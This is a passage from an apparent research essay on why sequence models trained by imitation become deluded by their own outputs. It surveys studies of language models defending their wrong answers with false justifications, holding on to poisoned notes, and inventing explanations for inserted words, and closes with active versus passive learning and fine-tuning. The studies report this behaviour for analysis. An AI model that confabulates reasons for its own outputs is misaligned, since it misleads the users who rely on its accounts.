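Developers who have only recordings might try to imitate counterfactual teaching by letting the model choose its first action and using the recorded one as the expert's answer. But if the two differ, the rest of the recording shows what followed the expert's action rather than the model's. Switching to a recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because that recording probably comes from a run with a different θ. Arm 3 is best in 60 percent of the recordings that begin with it, but only 20 percent of the time when the model picks it at random. With unlimited recordings, developers could estimate the 60 percent more precisely but still couldn't learn the 20 percent.

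A variation on the two boxes shows why no method can solve this problem from the recordings alone. Suppose both boxes are empty until someone opens one, and a hidden assistant then puts the prize in the open box. Every recording shows a person opening a box and finding a prize, with each box chosen half the time, exactly as in the recordings of the informed expert. But a person who guesses now always wins. A method that has only the recordings must predict the same result in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one. Ortega and colleagues make the same point formally. If the action came before θ and determined it, intervening would give the same answer as conditioning.

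Additional assumptions can fill the gap. Suppose a designer knows that one arm is best throughout each run and that the expert's pulls depend only on which arm that is. Software could then, in principle, estimate the 0.6 and the 0.75 from long recordings and leave out the first factor for the model's own pulls. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues described building such assumptions into the training of a large sequence model as an open problem. Wrong assumptions cause errors too. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that treats its actions as interventions but has a wrong causal model. If the results of its actions happen to agree with that model, the agent can keep it forever.

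### Learning from the results

An expert on call is expensive and not strictly necessary. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader who can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall. The recordings show only that the trader bought or sold and then made a profit. A model that copies the trader loses money half the time but predicts a profit after every trade. Their remedy is to let the model trade, record the real outcomes, and train it further on them.

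In prize-or-frog, a model that opened 1,000 boxes would find about 500 frogs, and training on those runs would lower its predicted chance of a prize from 100 percent to 50. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining removes the delusion in a simple setting with a single hidden factor, and a small experiment with a simulated padlock supports the result. The new data must replace the recordings or be labeled as the model's own. A model trained on 1,000 expert runs and 1,000 of its own without labels would predict a prize 75 percent of the time, when the correct figure is 100 percent for the expert and 50 percent for the model.

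Swamy and colleagues' guarantee for on-policy learners also covers learners that have recordings of the expert and can act, but cannot ask the expert questions. Such a learner can adjust its behavior until its own runs resemble the expert's.

Both remedies depend on results from outside the model. Retraining on text the model wrote without any response from a reader, database or test adds nothing that could contradict the original guess. Asking a model for the action that usually precedes success doesn't remove the error either. Ortega and colleagues point out that the request for success is itself a choice, so conditioning on it can distort the probabilities for θ in the same way.

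### When it makes little difference

If the model can observe everything that influenced the expert, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. A model that sees θ = 2 written on the table learns nothing more about θ from its own pick, and P(o | θ, a) is the same whether the expert or the model opened the box. The two predictions also differ little when the observations nearly determine θ, as on ALVINN's single-lane road.

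A less reliable expert also weakens the delusion, as in the button experiment. But in the five-armed bandit, the results from a bad arm lower the odds that it is the best arm by a factor of only about 1.7 per pull on average. A model that keeps pulling its favorite arm can therefore stay deluded even if the expert picks the best arm only about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for picking at random.

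A clue also helps less the later it arrives. Suppose a clue favors arm 1 over arm 3 by 1,000 to one. If it comes after one failed pull of arm 3, a model that conditions on its own pulls still favors arm 1 by 500 to one. After ten failed pulls, the model already favors arm 3 by 1,024 to one, and the same clue only brings the odds back to about even.

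## Do language models treat their own words as evidence?

The calculations about boxes and menus describe an ideal learner, but researchers can test whether trained language models behave the same way. If they do, a model that writes down a guess should become more confident in whatever the guess implies, and its confidence should rise more than if a label had marked the same words as unreliable. In the restaurant example, cheeseburgers are 60 percent likely to be on the menu, and staff describe the menu correctly 95 percent of the time. A model that has just written "we serve cheeseburgers", and reads this as a staff member's statement, should raise the probability that cheeseburgers are on the menu to 0.57/0.59, or about 97 percent. If a note explains that a random number generator picked the words, the probability should stay at 60 percent.

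The prediction is that a model becomes more confident in a claim after writing it, so high confidence alone isn't evidence for this. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, use "delusion" differently, to mean a wrong answer in which the model is more confident than it is, on average, in its correct ones. Between 8 and 31 percent of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's answers to trivia questions were delusions in this sense, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. But the model may have been just as confident before it wrote anything, for instance because its training data repeated a false claim.

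### Defending a wrong first answer

GPT-4 once answered that 9,677 is not a prime number because 13 × 745 = 9,677. The product is actually 9,685, and when researchers asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 is a factor of 9,677, it said no. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) collected such cases using 500 yes/no questions on each of three topics: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of 12 flights connects two cities.

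In more than 95 percent of their responses, ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered yes or no before showing any reasoning. ChatGPT was wrong on 60 percent of the questions and GPT-4 on 83 percent, and both justified every wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues then extracted the false claims from these justifications and asked the same model about them in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67 percent of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87 percent.

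The pattern fits the prediction. People who write that a number is not prime usually know a factor, so a model that treats its own "No" as informed should predict that a factor exists. But the design exaggerates both parts of the result. Every number in the first set was prime, while only about 11 percent of the numbers in that range are, so "No" is a sensible guess for a number picked at random. The claims in the second stage were all false, so a model that tends to answer no would look better informed than it is.

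Zhang and colleagues suggest a simpler cause: training rewards continuations that are consistent with the text so far. On this account, the model can supply two factors for 9,677 without becoming more confident that it has any, because a sentence that begins "No, it can be factored into" requires two numbers. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer cut the error rate to zero on the senator questions, at most 10 percent on the primes and at most 30 percent on the flights. But in about 95 percent of the cases GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a claim it would reject if asked about it separately.

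Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, kept the error fixed and changed who appeared to have made it. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own reply starts with that wrong answer, and the model continues from there. The *blind spot* is 1 minus the ratio of the success rate on errors in the model's reply to the success rate on errors in the user's message. A model that reaches the right answer for 80 percent of the errors in the user's message but only 28 percent of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average over 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5 percent.

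The two versions differ in more than apparent authorship, because a new reply gives the model a natural place to object, while a reply that already contains "The answer is 3" looks finished. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to role. The size of the effect also depends on using planted errors that the models could spot. When Tsui put mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected into the user's message, the models caught only 4 to 11 percent of them.

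Tsui traces the blind spot to the example conversations that developers use for fine-tuning. In several common collections, the median example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 and 170 such words. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 percent. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot.

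Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89 percent without any training, so the written error probably had not convinced the models that 1 + 1 = 3. But the models may have taken "Wait" in their own replies as evidence of a mistake, even though the experimenter had added it. People who write "Wait" after a calculation have usually noticed a mistake. A useful control would be to add the word after correct answers too and count how often the models abandon them.

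### Showing and hiding the model's answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the closest existing test of the prediction in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then asked for a final answer, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". This second request also included advice, supposedly from another language model of stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

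Seeing its own answer gives the model no new information about the city, because the answer came from knowledge it still has. If it gave option b a probability of 75 percent and then wrote "b", the probability should stay at 75 percent. If it counted the answer as an independent opinion that is right three times out of four, the odds would rise from 3:1 to 9:1, and the probability to 90 percent.

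| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model changed its answer, average over all advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Model changed its answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Confidence above the ideal level, no advice | 0 points | 21 points |
| Model changed its answer when told that another model gave the first one | 31.3% | 33.2% |

When the model was shown its own answer and given no advice, it never changed that answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same bias. Kumaran and colleagues also checked that the model wasn't simply copying. They asked which of two numbers is even, then replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time and its own correct answer 8.8 percent of the time. The bias also persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so it did not depend on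 the model favoring the prompt over what it had learned in training.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. A careful reasoner would do the opposite of what the model did, giving some weight to another model's answer, because it is a second opinion, and none to its own. The result also contradicts the simplest version of self-delusion, in which a model can't tell its own words from anyone else's and so reacts to both in the same way. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, like that of people who become more attached to an option once they have chosen it.

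The result is still compatible with the theory. Fine-tuning data consist largely of polished answers in the assistant's role, often written by people who knew the subject. A model trained on them may learn that words in the assistant's role are reliable, and so treat its own guesses as reliable, but not answers attributed to "another LLM". The experiment had no condition in which the first answer came from a human expert, so it can't show whether the model treats its own answer as an expert's or just sticks to what it has said.

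The model also overreacted to criticism. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Showing the answer roughly halved the rate at which the model gave in to opposing advice. In the menu example, the model's own statement outweighs the customer's objection, but a user might see either stubbornness or too much deference, depending on which bias is stronger in a given conversation.

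### Notes, labels and reasoning

A model that works on one task for many hours reads far more of its own text than a model that answers a single question. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a report on Google's models of that name, describes one of them playing the video game Pokémon. In remakes of the game, the player has to bring a thirsty guard an item called TEA. Gemini became fixated on this item while playing the original version, where it doesn't exist.

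The report calls the more general problem "context poisoning". False statements about the game enter the goals and summaries that the model reads at later steps, and correcting them can take a very long time. Some of these statements came from a second copy of Gemini that gave the model guidance. One result was a strategy of deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint. For a second run, the developers told the model to act as a player new to the game and disregard what it knew.

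Self-delusion could produce this kind of persistence. Suppose the model searches for TEA, fails, and rewrites its notes, which still list TEA as a goal. The failed search halves the model's odds that TEA exists, but the model counts the rewritten note as a new report, which triples them. Each round multiplies the odds by 1.5, so after ten rounds they are about 58 times as high as at the start. If the model did not treat its notes as evidence, ten failed searches would divide the odds by 1,024.

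The Pokémon account is an illustration, not a test, because it includes no run with the same notes under a different label. A model also has good reason to trust its notes, since they may be its only record of what it saw hours earlier and most of them may be true. Notes that marked each entry as an observation or a guess would let a model discount only the guesses.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, measured a similar effect in models that listen to speech and name the speaker's emotion. Such systems often process a recording in short pieces and put the previous label into the prompt for the next piece. The researchers used 120 pieces, 20 for each of six emotions, and tested each piece with all six possible previous labels. The model named the right emotion 72.5 percent of the time without a previous label and 30.4 percent of the time with one.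 Adding the label changed 66 percent of its answers, although the audio was identical.

Five of the six inserted labels were wrong for each piece, so the drop measures how strongly a label can influence the model, not how often the system would fail in use. The model followed a wrong label between 5 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the label. Seven of the ten prompts that Liu and colleagues tried told the model to ignore the previous label, but it still followed wrong labels at least 59.7 percent of the time under every prompt. The method that worked kept the label out of the prompt, let the model judge the new audio on its own, and then combined the result with the earlier judgment.

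Some of this influence is legitimate, because emotions usually last longer than one piece of audio and the earlier label was based on real sound. On unclear pieces, a correct previous label raised accuracy by 17 to 41 points. But the model gives the label too much weight. The experiment also didn't compare the model's own labels with the same labels from someone else.

An agent's written reasoning can also dominate its actions. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each of 3,194 steps, the model saw the whole grid but none of its earlier moves, reasoned in writing and then chose a direction. In three examples where it moved into a wall, the model correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.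 When the researchers replaced part of its reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its move followed the inserted text. Changing the model's internal representations directly had much less effect.

It is often sensible for a model to rely on its own written reasoning. Unlike a one-word guess, that reasoning can contain intermediate results that the model did not have before and can use later without calculating them again.

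The same study gives some evidence against the idea that writing down a guess makes a model confident. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose a move. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35 percent in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92 percent in the last quarter. The rise was nearly the same when they counted only points before the text first named a move as a decision. Among 753 decisions with a clear written commitment, the preference had almost always settled before the commitment appeared, typically about 520 tokens earlier. The written decision mostly recorded a choice the model had already made, though the earlier reasoning may have contributed to that choice.

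### Recognizing its own text

To discount its own words, a model first has to recognize them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in the model's uncertainty about the next token. They measured this by *entropy*,

H = −Σ_w π(w) log π(w)

which is zero when the model is certain and log k when it considers k tokens equally likely. On text that the model had written itself, entropy was three to four times lower than on other text. In one comparison, the median for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was 0.02 on its own replies and 1.74 on web pages. The second value is what a model would have if it hesitated between about six equally likely tokens.

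Web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so Asvin G. and Lindsey also had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If Llama's answers were easier to predict in general, all the models would have had low entropy on them.

The base version of Llama, which had only the initial training on human text, showed no such gap. The gap was also essentially absent in chat models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 at about 70 billion. In OLMo 3, which was released in versions from successive stages of training, the gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, but only for text in the assistant's role. Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers extended it to text outside that role, and reinforcement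 learning then widened it.

The first two stages are off-policy, so a model can apparently come to react differently to its own text without being trained on any of it. Asvin G. and Lindsey offer a tentative explanation. Fine-tuning makes the model more certain about what comes next in the assistant's role. When it then writes in that role, it expects most of the tokens, and expected tokens make it more certain about the ones that follow.

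In one experiment, adding a single unlikely token to a fixed text raised the entropy of the model's predictions, and adding a likely one lowered it. In the chat format, entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as the model expected on average. Shifting the model's internal activations toward the pattern that normally goes with surprise also raised entropy. This mechanism doesn't require any concept of authorship, because a model's own text is usually unsurprising to it, as a plausible false claim would be.

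Models can also report that someone has tampered with their replies. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and say why it is interesting, but started its reply with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model usually reported that someone else had written the opening. The researchers then replaced its stored internal state for the question with the state from a request to describe haggis. In four of five topics tested this way, the probability of reporting tampering dropped below 1 percent. The model had evidently compared the opening with the reply it had planned after reading the question.

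In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested when Anthropic's Claude models accept a word in their own reply as intended. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he added the activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the earlier sentence, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable. In a related test, the best models noticed an artificially added concept only about 20 percent of the time.

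Models rarely identify tampering unless asked about it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 open models by replacing every "the" in a model's answer with another word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. The tokens after each replacement became more surprising to every model, yet fewer than 0.1 percent of the replies stated that someone had swapped a word. Depending on the model, 1 to 46 percent of replies remarked on an odd word at all. When models explained the odd word, they usually blamed a typo, a mistake in the user's question or a joke of their own, as when one wrote, "I was trying to be playful".

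The increase in surprise doesn't prove that the models recognized text they hadn't written, since "scarf" in place of "the" would surprise any reader. The invented explanations are more informative because they suggest that a model can detect that a word is odd and still treat it as its own.

### Telling the explanations apart

A model that recognizes its own text could discount it as evidence, but none of these results shows that models do so. A model that becomes more certain after reading its own words could equally be treating them as confirmation. In prize-or-frog, a model that discounts its pick has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, about what is in the box, while a deluded model has an entropy of zero. But the entropy that Asvin G. and Lindsey measured mostly concerns the model's own next words, not a response from outside. A model that nearly always continues in the same way is right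 to be certain about its next word, whatever it has just claimed about the world.

A better experiment would have the model predict something outside itself. Suppose researchers invent a restaurant, ask a model what it serves, and then have the model look up the menu in a database. Before the database replies, they record the probability the model gives each possible reply. They also ask the model again what the restaurant serves, without showing it the reply. With the figures from the menu example, the explanations lead to different predictions for a model that has just written "cheeseburgers".

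| How the model treats its own statement | Probability that the database lists cheeseburgers | Probability that the model repeats "cheeseburgers" |
|---|---|---|
| As a staff member's statement | 97% | 92% |
| As a claim it should stick to | 60% | close to 100% |
| As a guess that adds no evidence | 60% | 59% |

The delusion and the habit of staying consistent both lead the model to repeat itself, and they differ only in what they predict about the database. The latitude experiment therefore can't show which explanation is right, because it recorded the model's own final answer. Two further conditions would make the results easier to interpret. If the same words came from an employee who had just read the menu, the result should be 97 percent whichever explanation is right, and if they came from a random number generator, it should be 60 percent.

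Researchers would have to insert both possible statements. A model tends to write what it already considers likely, so a statement it chose itself would seem to predict the database's reply even if the statement had no influence. They should also read the probabilities for the reply directly, because a model that has to put its confidence into words may again stay consistent with its earlier statement. And they should test the base model along with the chat model, since the theory applies most directly to a model that has learned only to predict what people wrote. Fine-tuning usually trains only the assistant's part of a conversation, so a chat model may predict a database's replies poorly for reasons unrelated to self-delusion.

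## What a model can learn only from its own actions

Looking something up in a database is an action, and the reply can correct a guess that a model could never have corrected by writing more text. The table lists four other things that a learner gets from acting and that recordings of an expert usually lack, using the example of the network that learned to drive from a person with a radio. For each, it gives a kind of recording that might serve instead.

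| What acting supplies | Example for the driving network | Recording that might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the situations the learner really reaches | How to steer back from half a meter off course | Drivers recovering from deliberate nudges |
| Effects of actions that no expert takes | How the car slides if it brakes hard on ice | A test program that tries actions at random |
| Outcomes of actions chosen without hidden information | How often the left branch is open for someone who hasn't heard the radio | Drivers without radios |
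| Ways of finding things out | Slowing down to look for a barrier before turning | Drivers without radios who slow down and look |

All of these recordings are possible in principle. In practice, someone has to make them, and a learner may need a great many.

Guidance is the hardest to record in advance because the situations where a learner needs it depend on its own mistakes, and the noise DART adds to demonstrations may not reproduce those mistakes.

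Records of random behavior show a model what unusual actions do, and the model can expect similar results from its own actions. If someone records stock trades decided by coin flips, about half make a profit, so a model trained on them correctly predicts a 50 percent chance of profit when it makes a trade itself. The trades don't have to be random, as long as the trader has no relevant information that is missing from the record. Trades by a novice who sees the same prices as the model would also work.

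Random behavior rarely gets far in tasks that need a long sequence of correct actions, such as the button presses that Ortega and Braun describe. Experts reach the reward every time, but recordings of them contain no searching because they already know the sequence. Published proofs similarly leave out the failed attempts.

### Imitating a learner

Recordings of someone who starts out ignorant and improves show both how they searched and what they found. Laskin, Wang and colleagues trained a transformer on such recordings in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). In one of their tasks, Dark Room, the player moves around a 9-by-9 grid and knows its own position but not the goal's. It gets a reward whenever it reaches the goal, and returns to the center after 20 steps.

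1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning program on many tasks, each with its own goal, and save everything it does from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 such histories for the grid tasks.
2. Train the transformer to predict each action from the several episodes before it.
3. Put the transformer in a new task with its weights fixed, and let it read its own growing history.

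The recorded program improves over time, so a model must work out from earlier episodes how the program would improve next to predict its actions accurately. In new tasks, the transformer explored, found the goal and went back to it. A transformer trained in the same way on expert runs alone failed to explore in most settings. Laskin and colleagues also gave both transformers samples of another program's play, taken from stages of its learning between nearly random and nearly expert. The expert-trained transformer improved slightly and then stayed at about the level it was shown, while the one trained on the improving program became nearly optimal. The method needed a context of two to four episodes to work well.

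In a harder version, the player has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them, and the transformer did almost as well as possible on tasks that were mostly not in that data.

This is ordinary behavior cloning, but it largely avoids self-delusion because the recorded program wasn't told where the goal was either. Its moves depended on the results of its earlier moves, which are in the record. The record may be incomplete in the grid tasks, where 100 copies of the program learned together but each history contains only one copy's moves. A copy may have headed for a goal that another had found. The method still worked, probably because the reward soon reveals the goal.

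Algorithm distillation shows that a model can learn to explore without exploring during its own training. But thousands of other programs had to explore first, and their episodes had to be short enough for the transformer to read several at once. Laskin and colleagues name the need for short episodes as the main limitation.

### Retraining on one's own attempts

If no suitable recordings exist, the model can make its own. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they flip each wrong switch once and open the padlock within 15 moves. A model trained on these games can learn the first ten positions but not the last five. It also learns that the padlock is open once a player has finished flipping, because that was true in every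 recorded game.

Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probability that the padlock was open and the true probability. They then trained the model further on its own attempts, labeling the failed ones as failures.

| Model | Delusion measure | Games in which it found the code |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.39 | 16.3% |
| Trained further on its own attempts | 0.18 | 17.1% |
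| Trained only on random attempts | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining taught the model that its guesses often fail, but it couldn't teach the model a code that changes with every game. A systematic search could have raised the success rate if the game allowed enough moves, since flipping one switch at a time in the right order covers all 32 settings of five switches in 31 flips. But the model had learned from experts who never search, so its own attempts probably contained few examples of searching well. After retraining, it made correct predictions about its own guesses but hadn't learned how to find out the code.

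The last row shows the weakness of random behavior. A player who sets the ten fixed switches at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right, while expert games show the correct settings immediately. Douglas and colleagues therefore recommend learning the structure of a task from recordings, then removing the delusion with a smaller amount of practice.

They also describe a second failure, which can occur even if the record contains everything. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart on each of three turns. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever comes later. Any other sequence loses.

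Suppose the recorded players choose at random, and the model has to play as the winners did. A player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, because two more random choices have to be diamonds. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But the model would win every game if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds on the later turns, as every winner who started with a diamond did.

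Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. The model chooses its first card as if an average player were going to choose the other two. It can't improve by predicting the random players better, because it already predicts them perfectly. If it trains instead on games it won itself, the later choices in the data are its own, and its first choice gradually improves.

| Stage | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
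|---|---|---|
| Random players | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model copying the winners among them | 33% | 67% |
| After training on its own wins once | 50% | 75% |
| Twice | 67% | 83% |
| Three times | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the best possible policy in any finite task of this kind, provided the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation.

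Researchers tested the idea on tic-tac-toe. A small transformer trained on all 255,168 possible games, then played to win against an opponent who moved at random. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5, its average score when it went first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round of training on its own games, and to 0.83 after a second. When it went second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had gone first in all the retraining games.

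The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. The measure of incoherence should eventually fall to zero, but when the model went first, the measure fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. However, the theory predicts a fall only in the long run, and this was only two rounds. The final scores are also modest, since a careful player who goes first beats a random opponent nearly every time.

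### When success was luck

The card-playing model chose its moves based on which ones winners had made. Researchers often build policies this way. They train a network to predict the recorded action from the situation and the total reward that followed, then set the reward input to a high value when the network acts. The Decision Transformer is a well-known example.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling task in which this fails however much data the network has. The recordings contain three actions in equal numbers. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third is also a bad gamble, and it never pays exactly 1. Among the recorded runs that paid 1, two thirds chose the safe action and one third won the gamble. A network asked for a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and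 its average reward is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

The mistake comes from discarding the runs in which the same gamble lost. Paster and colleagues prove that a network of this kind can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a recorded run reached it gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. The goal of winning a fixed reward from a gamble fails this test because a run that won must have been lucky.

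The ESPER method sorts recorded runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict what the environment does next. It labels every run with its group's average reward, and the network learns to choose actions given those labels. In the gambling task, one group might hold all the runs that took the −2.5 gamble, whether they won or lost.

| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER |
|---|---|---|
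| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, opponent with random moves | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a number puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The best possible average is 1 in each task. ESPER learned from recordings alone, so a learner can stop crediting actions for lucky outcomes without acting itself. This works because the recordings include the gambles that lost. The informed stock trader's data contains no losing trades, and regrouping the recordings can't recover the missing losses.

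Training a model on its own successes also removes the effect of luck, but more slowly. If a safe action always wins and a gamble wins half the time, each round of training halves the odds that the model gambles rather than plays it safe.

### A passive learner with an active learner's data

These examples are small enough that we can identify what the recordings lack. In larger tasks, a learner can fail on data that appear to contain everything it needs. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled pairs of kittens so that both saw the same surroundings but only one controlled the movement. Only the kittens that controlled the movement developed normal visually guided behavior. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this design to programs that learn to play Atari games.

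The active and passive programs are both networks that estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. They usually pick the action with the highest estimate and occasionally pick one at random. The active program played the games and trained on the resulting data. The passive program started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive program generally did much worse. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of the situations in the data.

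Suppose action A is worth 10 and action B is worth 5 in some situation, but a network estimates B at 12. If the active program makes this error, it tries B, gets 5 and lowers its estimate. If the passive program makes the same error, the active program keeps choosing A, so the data contain few examples of B that could correct the estimate. The passive program then chooses B whenever it plays.

Researchers had often blamed *bootstrapping*, in which a network trains partly on its own estimates of future reward, so an error in one estimate spreads to others. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by changing one thing at a time.

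| Change | Effect on the passive program |
|---|---|
| It trains on the active program's estimates of future reward | Gap shrinks a little |
| The active program picks random actions more often | Gap shrinks substantially |
| It trains on a larger store of past games | Decline is mostly slower, not absent |
| It trains more on the same data | Results get worse |
| 10 to 20 percent of its data come from its own play | Gap shrinks substantially |
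| Half of its data come from its own play | Gap disappears |
| It shares the active network's layers and trains only the last one | It does as well as the active program |

They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem, which arises because the data rarely contain alternative actions and the network extrapolates wrongly to them.

In a further test, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained program that already played well, kept the original fixed, and trained the copy on games that the original continued to play. In all but the easiest games, the copy quickly got worse. Training changed the copy, but its data still came from the policy it had started with. Thinking Machines Lab suspected the same problem when a language model got worse from training on its own responses.

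The experiment is weaker evidence about imitation than it might seem, because the passive program tried to work out from recorded rewards which action was best rather than copy the active program. Working that out requires good estimates for actions the data hardly contain. When Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive program to reproduce the active network's outputs instead, the gap became much smaller and closed completely in some games.

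*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that differences in effective rank, a measure of how many independent features a network uses, could not satisfactorily explain how badly passive programs did. Low rank was a possible explanation because it could have made a passive program's network less able to learn.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, studied programs that learn a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and then practice inside its predictions. Over 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots, the passive programs tended to do worse, although a world model might have been expected to help them, since the way a robot's leg moves doesn't depend on who is learning. Their policies learned to exploit errors in the world model and then led them into situations the data didn't cover. In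 some tasks, though, passive programs learned faster because they had good runs available from the start.

When Chen and colleagues trained the passive program only on the later, more skilled half of the active program's data, it performed even worse. Data from a program that sought out situations where its predictions were uncertain usually helped. But on hard tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, this data contained too much irrelevant behavior, and a mixture of exploration and ordinary practice could work better.

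Chen and colleagues also let the passive program act only when necessary. Every 5,000 steps, they compared the world model's error on the program's own runs with its error on the stored ones. If the ratio exceeded 1.35, the program collected 2,000 steps of its own. On average, this new data equaled about 6 percent of the stored dataset, which was enough for the passive program to match the active one's performance. That figure excludes the test runs needed for the comparison.

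### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in language models

Language model developers face the same choice after initial training on human text. *Supervised fine-tuning* is behavior cloning on example answers, usually from people or another model, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful answers.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The last two rows of the table show results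 for new images with the old rules.

| Test | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new suit color | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
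| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered the score in every row, and reinforcement learning raised it. Part of the advantage came from a checker that commented on each answer, after which the model could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one check per problem, reinforcement learning raised the score on the new card values by only 0.5 points, compared with 6 points when they allowed ten. The model had learned to use the checker's comments as well as to produce better first answers.

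Reinforcement learning also depended on how much fine-tuning came before it. Without any, the starting model gave long, unstructured replies, the software couldn't extract an answer to reward, and every run failed. Too much fine-tuning did damage that reinforcement learning could not undo.

Several tests in 2026 found that the contrast depends on the fine-tuning procedure. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 math problems with long worked solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, they saw the usual pattern of large gains in math and small gains or losses elsewhere. After eight passes, accuracy outside math had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on difficult science questions and from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on programming.

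Performance on other subjects often fell early in training and recovered later, so a short experiment would have measured it at its lowest point. Low-quality solutions reduced the programming score to 20.4 percent. Smaller models gained little or got worse, and produced longer answers without better reasoning. Long worked solutions also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

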